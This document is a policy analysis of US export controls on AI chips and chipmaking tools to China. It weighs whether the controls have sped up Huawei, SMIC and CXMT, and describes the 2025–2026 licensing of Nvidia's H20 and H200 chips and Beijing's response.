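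Opponents also worry about customers in the rest of the world. The Brookings commentary points to "edge" devices, such as phones, laptops, connected cars and factory equipment, which increasingly share AI work with data centres. Huawei has sold vast numbers of these in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. A company there choosing data-centre chips has some reason to pick the brand its devices already use. Most buyers will ignore that reason while American chips are much better. If the difference becomes small, they may choose Huawei to match their devices, and whole countries could run AI on Huawei equipment from the phone to the data centre.

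ITIF argues that unpredictable rules make the problem worse by pushing foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. It was writing about the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to some 120 countries, but local data-centre companies in the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out could now make the same complaint. Unpredictability also gives manufacturers abroad another reason to design products without American parts.

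*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, mentions that Western companies that lose business in China also reportedly become less able to follow its chip industry. The government then has less information for judging whether its controls work.

Opponents of tighter controls dispute supporters' claim that the gains exceed the costs. They want to spread American technology as widely as possible. The first principle in Huang's Senate statement is that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology. ITIF wants Washington to help American companies grow in Africa, Europe, Southeast Asia and the Americas, so that within a decade those companies depend much less on China.

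### Controls among allies must be agreed

If only one country restricts a product, the buyer can go to a supplier in another. Balbontin gives the example of machines that test finished chips, which the American company Teradyne and the Japanese company Advantest both make. American controls stopped Teradyne from supplying Huawei but did not bind Advantest, so Huawei bought its machines from Advantest instead. Between 2020 and 2024, Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43% to 58%, and Teradyne's fell by roughly as much. Balbontin therefore recommends that Washington apply export controls "jointly with allies, or not at all".

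This formula leaves open how the allies come to join, so a supporter of the MATCH Act could endorse it. American toolmakers that have lost business to foreign rivals would be better off if Washington forced those rivals to stop selling too. The Dutch government and ASML, however, want a say in the decision.

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said in late 2022 that the Netherlands would not simply copy the American rules. The Dutch later adopted their own controls, and in September 2024 they took over Washington's licensing of two older ASML lithography models. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, warned in January 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it could not buy them. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, suggested in 2024 that the American campaign was increasingly about economics. In January 2025 Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, and his colleague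 Henna Virkkunen issued a joint statement against the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to some EU members and not others.

These complaints start from the losses that controls impose on allies. When the Netherlands restricts ASML, it gives up sales, tax revenue and some goodwill in Beijing. A government may accept this if it agrees about the danger and helped decide what to restrict. If Washington decides alone, the same government has less reason to enforce the controls strictly and more reason to look for suppliers outside American jurisdiction. The London institute Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to plan their own industries around. Since 2025, however, the White House has loosened chip controls while Congress has tried to tighten them. Chatham House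 advises allied states to be careful about relying on AI technology they do not control.

Supporters assume that companies and governments will comply. This assumption matters a great deal for ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines, because Washington largely leaves the Dutch and Japanese governments to control their export. Those who want controls agreed with allies would negotiate a common list and enforce it together. ITIF would also offer allied toolmakers bigger markets in friendly countries to make up for the sales they lose in China.

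### Chip controls cannot do what Washington asks of them

The Georgia Tech-based Internet Governance Project rejects the idea of an AI race. Its 2026 commentary on the MATCH Act argues that AI improves in increments and that no finish line gives the winner supreme power. If so, a lead of six or nine months in chips has no special value at any particular moment. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the commentary argues that how well a country uses AI across its economy is what counts. It cites the war in Iran as a warning against expecting too much from better hardware. American forces had faster chips and more precise weapons, but they did not bring down the government or keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

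Chatham House takes a more moderate position. It accepts that controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies and will remain useful, but it objects to treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. It argues that smuggling grows with demand, and that better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Smaller models can also be very valuable in specific uses without the best hardware. The Internet Governance Project adds that less efficient chips use more power for each calculation, but that this matters less to operators with cheap electricity. China has been connecting its data-rich eastern provinces to data centres in the west, where energy costs less.

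According to CSIS, export controls may work better on chipmaking tools than on chips. Factories produce chips by the millions, and smugglers can hide them inside other equipment, while the tools come in small lots and are heavy and hard to move, install and maintain. Even so, controls on tools matter only while the United States and its allies have something China needs, and Chinese firms may get by with products that are "nearly as good". CSIS also thinks Chinese research could leapfrog current technology, with advances such as transistors made from new two-dimensional materials and a chip based on carbon nanotubes. These would have to go from the laboratory to mass production before they could replace anything Nvidia sells.

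The commentary describes the controls as a "short-term palliative" and calls for much more public money to research chips and train engineers. The Internet Governance Project also wants the United States to advance faster rather than obstruct China, but it would rely more on companies selling freely around the world than on public spending.

Chatham House suggests adding computing thresholds for training powerful models, limits on who may query a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. China would find it harder to get around all of these controls than any one of them. The November 2026 rule on data centres was a step in this direction. Chatham House therefore opposes relying on chip controls but has little objection to vertical reach.

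Most of these doubts are about how much the controls achieve. The supporters' five premises also rest on the assumption that a country's place in AI depends largely on how many good accelerators it has, and the objectors question that too.

### Who profits from which argument

Nvidia would earn more if Washington let it sell more. The National (2025) reported that its CEO, Jensen Huang, met senators in December 2025 to press them to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing a year later, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of spending years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026). ASML has a similar interest in selling tools, and industry associations such as SEMI represent members that do business in China. ITIF's supporters include corporations, according to a disclosure note on Castro's article.

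Supporters of tighter controls also have financial interests. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American memory maker, is a driving force behind the MATCH Act. Micron competes with Chinese memory companies that need foreign tools to expand, much as Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. Nearly all the arguments in this debate come from parties with a financial interest, so that interest alone is not enough to refute them.

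A speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to take his word. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* recounts that Huang used to say with certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, a claim outsiders could not easily check. On 3 December he told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Anyone who relied on his earlier assurance now has good reason to want independent evidence.

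Researchers can test the claim that denying China chips builds up Huawei without relying on Huang's honesty. They can count Huawei's chips, compare its investment before and after each new control, and see what Chinese companies buy when they have a choice. Nvidia's interest is a reason to ask what evidence the company has left out, but it would be odd to reject the claim because Nvidia makes it and then accept it from Brookings, which doesn't sell chips.

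### Where the objections conflict

Opponents often say both that the controls do not work, because Chinese companies get the chips anyway, and that they force China to build its own. These claims limit each other. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 80 units of computing power a year from Nvidia if there were no controls. With direct sales banned, that demand divides into three parts:

80 = smuggled and rented chips + extra sales for Huawei and other Chinese makers + unmet demand

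If smuggling and rental supply 70 units, Chinese chipmakers can gain at most 10, and the controls have done little to build them up. If smuggling and rental supply only 10, Huawei and its domestic rivals could supply up to 70. Any of those units they cannot produce are a shortage, which is what supporters of the controls want.

The same calculation weakens the complaint about lost revenue, because Nvidia has already been paid for most of the chips that smugglers resell or that foreign data centres rent out to Chinese customers. With 70 units reaching China in these ways, Nvidia has lost about 10 units of sales.

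Opponents can reconcile the two claims by treating them as successive stages. The controls cause a shortage at first, Huawei expands to fill it, and after some years the controls no longer limit supply. This position is coherent, but it concedes that the controls work in the meantime. Opponents can also reconcile the claims using Castro's point about uncertainty, since a company that can get enough Nvidia chips today may still order from Huawei as insurance. Such orders would probably be smaller than those of a company with no other supplier. They would also result as much from changes in US policy as from the strictness of the rules.

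Huang made both claims in one interview in May 2026, saying in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* that China does not need Nvidia's chips and that Huawei is "flourishing in our absence". Both can be true if Huawei already makes enough to meet Chinese demand. But then allowing Nvidia to sell to China, the remedy he favours, may come too late, because customers with all the chips they need will not become dependent on Nvidia. Castro notes that Chinese industry associations and government agencies have often opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its restrictions.

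The opponents also disagree about controls on chipmaking tools. ITIF would keep the allied controls on advanced equipment, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Yet the argument that refusing to sell chips creates a Chinese chipmaker implies that refusing to sell tools should also create a Chinese toolmaker, as Wennink warned. The Internet Governance Project thinks this is already happening and points to the growing share of domestic equipment in Chinese factories. ITIF answers that China may eventually find ways around the tool controls but will struggle to do so in the near term.

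Selling chips while withholding chipmaking tools would at least be consistent. Huawei would face a strong competitor at home and would struggle to make enough good chips to win customers back. This policy would cost Nvidia little and put much of the burden on ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers, so it would depend on the same allied governments that object to taking instructions from Washington.

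## Whether the controls have sped up China's chip industry

China makes far more AI chips than it did in October 2022, when the main controls began, but production would probably have grown anyway. The objection that the controls backfired holds only if production grew faster than it would have if Nvidia had kept selling freely. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of China's plans before the controls, Huawei's output since, and how restricted companies have fared compared with similar unrestricted ones.

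### Plans older than the controls

The Chinese government published a national plan for the chip industry in 2014 and set up a state investment fund to pay for it. A year later, its Made in China 2025 strategy called for Chinese producers to supply 70% of the country's core components and materials by 2025. In May 2024 Beijing announced another chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, which CSIS's *Collateral Damage* counts as the third round of state-led investment in a decade. The earlier funds date from 2014 and 2019, so the third arrived roughly on schedule and may not have been a response to the American controls, though it was the largest.

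Before 2019 the Chinese government could subsidise a domestic supplier, but it could not easily persuade Huawei to buy an inferior part while a better one was on sale. American restrictions took the better part off the market. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the restrictions are "inadvertently catalyzing a more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious push" for self-sufficiency, even while they limit access to frontier technology in the short term. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission of the American controls of 2020 to 2023, also finds that Chinese production capacity grew in that period, but describes the growth as "likely supported by long-planned industrial-policy strategies".

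These accounts are compatible, since the Chinese government's plans could have provided the money while US controls provided the customers. Whether more customers lead to more chips depends on what limits production, and Huawei's experience is the best evidence of what those limits are.

### Huawei after 2019

BIS restricted Huawei earlier and more severely than any other Chinese chip designer. The company's research spending jumped in 2019, when BIS put it on the Entity List, and then grew more slowly than it had before the listing. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, report that Huawei spent 59.6 billion yuan on research and development in 2015 and 101.5 billion in 2018, an increase of about 19% a year. Spending rose by 30% in 2019, to 131.6 billion, and then by only about 7% a year, to 161.5 billion in 2022.

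Huawei lost more than a quarter of its revenue in 2021. Many companies would have cut research after such a loss, so even slow growth in research spending took some determination. Growth has since picked up. People's Daily Online's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), a state media report, puts research spending at 121.38 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. If Huawei spends as much in the second half, growth since 2022 will average about 11% a year, still below the rate before the listing.

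Huawei's phone processors show how much time it lost. Its Mate 40 phone of October 2020 had a 5-nanometre Kirin processor made by TSMC. Once TSMC stopped supplying it, Huawei had no comparable source. New Kirin chips returned to its phones in 2023, made by SMIC on a 7-nanometre process. TSMC had started mass-producing chips on a similar process in 2018. Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

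Huawei's production of accelerators recovered faster, but partly with foreign parts. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production, reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Huawei also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before the American control on HBM took effect. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, found processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Many of them are evidence of evasion and stockpiling more than of a Chinese industry that could do without foreign suppliers.

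The Ascend 950, the main model of 2026, relies much more on SMIC. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, probably because SMIC has trouble making large dies without defects. Huawei also split the chip into two versions. The 950PR, in production since early 2026, seems to use memory that is slower but more plentiful than HBM. Huawei planned the 950DT, which has faster memory, for the last quarter of the year. Both perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

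In September 2026 Huawei presented its next model, the Ascend 960. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the version for training AI models will arrive nine months ahead of the previous schedule. Huawei also admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, expects commercial sales in 2027 and says Huawei still trails Nvidia's top chips.

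If Huawei already sells every accelerator it can make, turning away another Nvidia customer lengthens the queue for Huawei's chips but does not raise its output this year. The extra orders may raise prices and attract investment, which could increase output later, but only if Huawei's suppliers can expand.

#### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term answer to its manufacturing problem is a technique it calls LogicFolding. A normal processor has one layer of transistors. LogicFolding divides the circuit between two or more dies, stacks them and joins them face to face with very dense copper connections. This fits more transistors over each square millimetre without making them smaller, and some signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long one across the chip.

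Huawei intends to start making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), which puts Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC. He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, announced the plan in May 2026. The name "1.4-nanometre" refers to density, since the chip would consist of stacked layers made with an older process. Epoch AI points out that it would still use more power, have a lower yield and cost more than a true 1.4-nanometre chip.

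The first product, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, followed in September. It has about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in its predecessor, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (2026), another state media report. Two complete layers at the predecessor's density would give 310 million, so Huawei has apparently folded only part of the chip. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* puts the first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, at around 2030. Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked layers made on a 1.6-nanometre process.

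LogicFolding is good evidence that the controls have changed the direction of Chinese research, because a company that could order from TSMC's best production lines would have had less reason to attempt anything so difficult so soon. It is weaker evidence of independence from foreign tools. Epoch AI finds that most of the tools for bonding one die to another, many of them European, fall outside the export controls, and suggests that this probably made the plan attractive. The controls do cover some of the tools Huawei would need to improve its yields and go beyond two layers.

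### What limits Chinese production

A Chinese-made accelerator needs processor dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT or a smaller company, XMC. The suppliers of both lag behind their foreign rivals, partly because of controls on tools and components.

SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints its finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older ones. This takes longer and makes misalignment more likely. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's process packs transistors about half as densely as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its latest chips, and that SMIC's next process will improve density by only about 20%.

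SMIC does not publish its yields, meaning the share of dies that work, for advanced chips. A simple model shows why they matter so much. If defects fall at random on a wafer, then

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. For the two Ascend designs, the share would be about 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre one. If SMIC's true yield is near that assumption, Huawei roughly doubled the share of working dies by making them smaller. Folding a chip into two layers makes the problem worse, because both layers have to work. Two 800-square-millimetre dies would both work less than 2% of the time.

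SMIC does not disclose its capacity for advanced chips, but a rough calculation suggests that this capacity was not the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s that year, which would need 2.14 million working dies at two per chip. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, of which about 50 would work at a 35% yield. Huawei would need about 3,500 wafers a month. Outside estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month, although phone processors and other designers' accelerators take up much of it.

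Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main bottleneck. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. About 750,000 will use the slower substitute, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. The stockpile should run out during the year.

CXMT is expanding its HBM production quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose figures Epoch AI uses, estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. It expects 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best foreign product, so each wafer yields less useful memory.

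The control on HBM is probably the best candidate for one that sped up a Chinese industry. Until December 2024, Chinese designers could buy HBM from Samsung, and CXMT would have had to win them over with a worse product. The control gave CXMT a guaranteed market. It also deprived Huawei of much of the output it could otherwise have had in 2026 and 2027, while CXMT was still learning to make HBM.

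China is trying to develop its own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch AI does not expect them to contribute before 2030. Until then, SMIC would stay at a transistor density roughly equivalent to a 5-nanometre process or worse. Much of its growth in the meantime relies on tools it still buys from foreign companies.

Chinese accelerators have gained a large share of sales in China. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, although the company acknowledged that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Analysts forecast that Chinese accelerators will supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

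Market share is a poor measure of whether the controls have sped up China's chip industry. If Chinese companies make 0.8 million accelerators and foreign companies sell 1.5 million in China, the domestic share is 35%. If controls then cut foreign sales to 0.3 million, the domestic share rises to 73%, even though Chinese production hasn't increased. Beijing has also caused part of the actual change in market share by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

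### Huawei and Nvidia in processing power

Counting chips understates Nvidia's lead over Huawei, since an Ascend chip is much less powerful than a current Nvidia accelerator. Epoch AI therefore converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing performance of one Nvidia H100.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
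| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million | under 4% |
| H100-equivalents, 2028, with Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
| H100-equivalents, 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory | 12–18 million | nearly 100 million (2028 level) | 12–18% |

The estimates for 2028 and 2030 are much less certain than those for 2026. The last row favors Huawei because it compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028. Smuggling HBM would help Huawei but would not close the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, which Epoch AI calls implausible, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

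Huawei does better on some other measures. The speed of running a large model often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also links far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in the version it planned for late 2026, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Large systems can make up for weak chips on some tasks, but communication between distant chips is slower, and Huawei has not published measurements that show by how much.

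Software could help Huawei catch up faster than these figures imply. Chinese developers who are short of computing power have a strong reason to get the most out of Ascend chips, and each problem they find helps Huawei improve CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. Opponents of the controls worry about this feedback, but it has had limited effect so far. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, failed to complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

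Huawei's September announcements did not change Epoch AI's overall view. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) account for the faster schedule and note that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of chips, but they still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

None of this refutes the objection by itself, because Huawei could be 25 times behind Nvidia and still be ahead of where it would have been without controls. The comparison is more relevant to the supporters' premise that China won't be able to replace foreign technology within the period that matters. On current estimates, that premise appears to hold until about 2030, mainly because controls on memory and lithography constrain Huawei's suppliers.

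### What happened to restricted companies

Economists have tried to estimate what would have happened without the controls by comparing restricted Chinese companies with similar unrestricted ones. Their results appear to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

The study most favourable to the objection concerns an older rule. In 2006 BIS proposed to control exports to China in 77 categories of goods with possible military uses. After a review it dropped 18 categories and imposed the rule on the other 59 in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used data for 2000 to 2013 to compare companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories. The first group's imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the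 second group's. Its research spending rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%.

The companies' Chinese suppliers responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in technologies related to the controlled products rose by 361%, but this increase was from a low base, since the probability that a supplier filed any such application rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. BIS considered the products' military usefulness and whether China could buy them elsewhere when it chose which 18 to spare, so the choice was not random. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Sales at the restricted companies also fell by 3.4%, so more research did not lead to more output. And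 a manufacturer that lost access to an American component in 2007 had an easier task than one that has to replace an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

Studies of the Entity List are less favourable to the objection. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 Chinese companies on the list with unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58% on average, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The fall in revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. Measures of solvency did not change significantly, which suggests that the companies shrank but did not fail. However, the sample covers only a small part of the 1,227 listed companies and leaves out any that stopped reporting. It also cannot show whether owners moved their business to a new company that BIS had not listed. All three researchers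 work for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

Patent filings by listed companies show a similar pattern. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched 182 of these companies with comparable ones in a sample of about 28,000. Listing reduced the number of patents they filed and the quality of those patents, measured by how often later patents cite them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies in fields that supply technology to the restricted fields filed slightly more patents, and companies in fields that use it filed fewer.

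Hayakawa and Yang offer an explanation for some of the disagreement. Several earlier studies had found that listed companies became more research-intensive, which they measured as research spending divided by total assets. That ratio can rise simply because a company shrinks. If a company's research spending stays at 6 million yuan while its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, the ratio rises from 6% to 6.4%. Hayakawa and Yang studied manufacturing and technology companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022. They found that research spending did not change significantly and assets fell by about 6%, although the fall in assets disappeared under an alternative method. Government subsidies to these companies rose by about 23%.

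Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions* reports that Chinese chip patent applications rose by 42% in a year, from 32,840 in 2022–2023 to 46,591 in 2023–2024, while American applications rose by 9%. These counts can mislead because there is no comparison group to show what Chinese companies would have filed without the controls, and China's patent applications had already been growing rapidly for years.

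The studies are easier to reconcile if restricted companies are considered separately from their suppliers. Companies that lose American inputs mostly shrink or stagnate, while Chinese companies that can supply substitutes gain customers and do more research. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, in New York Fed work summarised by Albertson and colleagues, also found that Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other non-American ones. For AI chips, the beneficiaries would be companies such as SMIC, CXMT and the toolmaker Naura. Any speed-up is therefore likely to appear at these companies years before it produces a competitive AI chip. None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls on AI chips.

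### A model of the trade-off

Controls can reduce China's supply of chips now and increase it later. A small model shows how long the reduction lasts. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the starting level of Chinese production, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output.

China buys 1.5 million foreign accelerators a year with open sales and gets 0.3 million under controls. In either case, Chinese companies make 0.8 million in the first year. Their output then grows by 40% a year with open sales. Under controls it grows by 60% a year, because they have more customers and more reason to invest. All figures below are in millions of chips.

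| Year | Annual supply, open sales | Annual supply, controls | Total so far, open sales | Total so far, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 22.1 | 22.8 |

Annual supply under controls overtakes after a little more than three years. The total takes longer, because China first has to make up for the chips it missed, and overtakes only in the sixth year. The general condition for the annual crossover is that the extra domestic output equals the lost imports:

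0.8 × (1.6^t − 1.4^t) = 1.5 − 0.3

where *t* is the number of years after the first.

Suppose that controls on tools and memory hold domestic growth to 45%. Chinese companies have the same eager customers but cannot expand as fast. Annual supply under controls then takes about six years to catch up instead of about three, and total supply does not overtake until the tenth year. If the tool controls pushed growth down to 40% or less, supply under controls would never catch up. Vertical reach therefore answers the backfire objection by making it harder for Chinese producers to supply the protected market that a ban on chips gives them.

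The model treats every chip as equal, which favours the objection. Nvidia's H200 does roughly twice as much work as the Ascend 950. If foreign chips have that advantage over Chinese ones, the annual crossover at 60% growth takes just over four years. With chips like Nvidia's B200, it takes about five and a half years. In practice, the foreign chips would also improve each year.

The weakest point is the difference between the growth rates, because nobody knows how fast Chinese production would have grown with open sales. Even the actual rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's processing power barely grows between 2026 and 2028 if it loses its foreign memory and has no substitute. The processing power of chips with Chinese HBM alone grows about eightfold over the same two years. Opponents of the controls can cite the eightfold growth as proof of acceleration, while supporters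 can cite the minimal growth as proof that the controls are working.

### When advanced AI arrives

The same model supports or undermines the case for the controls depending on which year matters. If the model starts in 2025, the totals at the end of three later years are as follows, again in millions of chips.

| End of year | Open sales | Controls, 60% growth | Controls, 45% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
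| 2027 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 2030 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 16.5 |
| 2034 | 70.9 | 148.3 | 74.3 |

Even if the controls speed up China's chip industry as much as opponents fear, they leave China with far fewer chips through 2027 than it would have without them. Under the same assumption, whether China has more or fewer chips in 2030 depends on whether the controls on chipmaking tools work. By 2034 it has more either way, but that result assumes a decade of 60% growth and shouldn't be taken literally.

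Several prominent forecasts fall in the early part of this period. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in a November 2026 update. The update's unanimous view is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people typically can, before 2028 above 50%. If such systems quickly settle the balance of power between states, the 2027 row matters most.

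Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the effects to take longer. They argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes the world. If they are right, a country's position may depend on the computing power it can deploy throughout the 2030s. The 2034 row would then be the better guide, and by that point China would also depend less on the suppliers through which Washington exerts pressure.

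The case for accepting some acceleration therefore weakens with time. If the decisive change that supporters expect has not come by the early 2030s, the chips denied to China in the 2020s will matter less each year. Lifting the controls at that point would not take away the orders, experience and investment that CXMT, SMIC and Huawei had gained because of them.

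## Whether selling chips keeps China dependent and pays for American research

Before October 2022, Nvidia sold China its best accelerators and dominated the market there, even though Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014. Opponents of the controls conclude that sales keep Chinese companies on American technology, and argue that the income pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Both claims got a rough test in 2025 and 2026, when Washington blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, and then allowed sales of a much better chip. If availability preserves dependence, Chinese purchases should have recovered each time sales were allowed.

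### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to send the chip to China. Nvidia reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and supply commitments that it could not use for other customers. AMD, which had made a similar chip for China, expected a charge of about $800 million.

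In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the dependence argument on television, saying the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese officials found his remarks insulting. China's internet regulator had meanwhile summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

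Nvidia sold no H20 chips to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and about $50 million worth in the next quarter. That was roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

China gave up fairly little by refusing the H20, because the chip has only about 15% of the H200's processing performance. The H200 was a harder test of Beijing's willingness to refuse American chips.

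### What the January 2026 rule allowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, which stopped manufacturers from designing a new chip for China just below the limits.

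To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- It certifies that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, or take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The total processing performance it ships to China and Macau in a given model stays at or below half of what American customers have received in that model since it went on sale.
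- No military, intelligence or weapons user is a party to the sale or gets remote access to the chips.
- The exporter names any intended remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A Chinese cloud company that rents out the chips does not pass on models trained on them to users whom the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the United States.

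The volume condition could matter a great deal. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, an August 2026 Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States allows each approved buyer up to 100,000 chips. Washington had approved about ten buyers. If all ten bought the maximum, Nvidia could send them a million H200s only after American customers had received two million.

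The rule also limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States, so an H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan has to go to America for testing before it goes to China. The US government collects its 25% tariff when the chip enters the country. BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company could hope for a licence to use H200s in China but had little chance of one elsewhere.

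### Beijing's answer

Although Washington would license Nvidia's H200 chips for use in China, Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use them elsewhere. *Two Can Play at That Game* (2026), by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Jordamøn, recounts that Chinese customs officers received orders in January to block H200 imports, while officials told companies to keep their Nvidia purchases for operations overseas. In April Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling H200s to China.

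In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the quantity shipped so far was still "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. China's state planning agency had to approve every purchase, and it steered buyers towards keeping most of their chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

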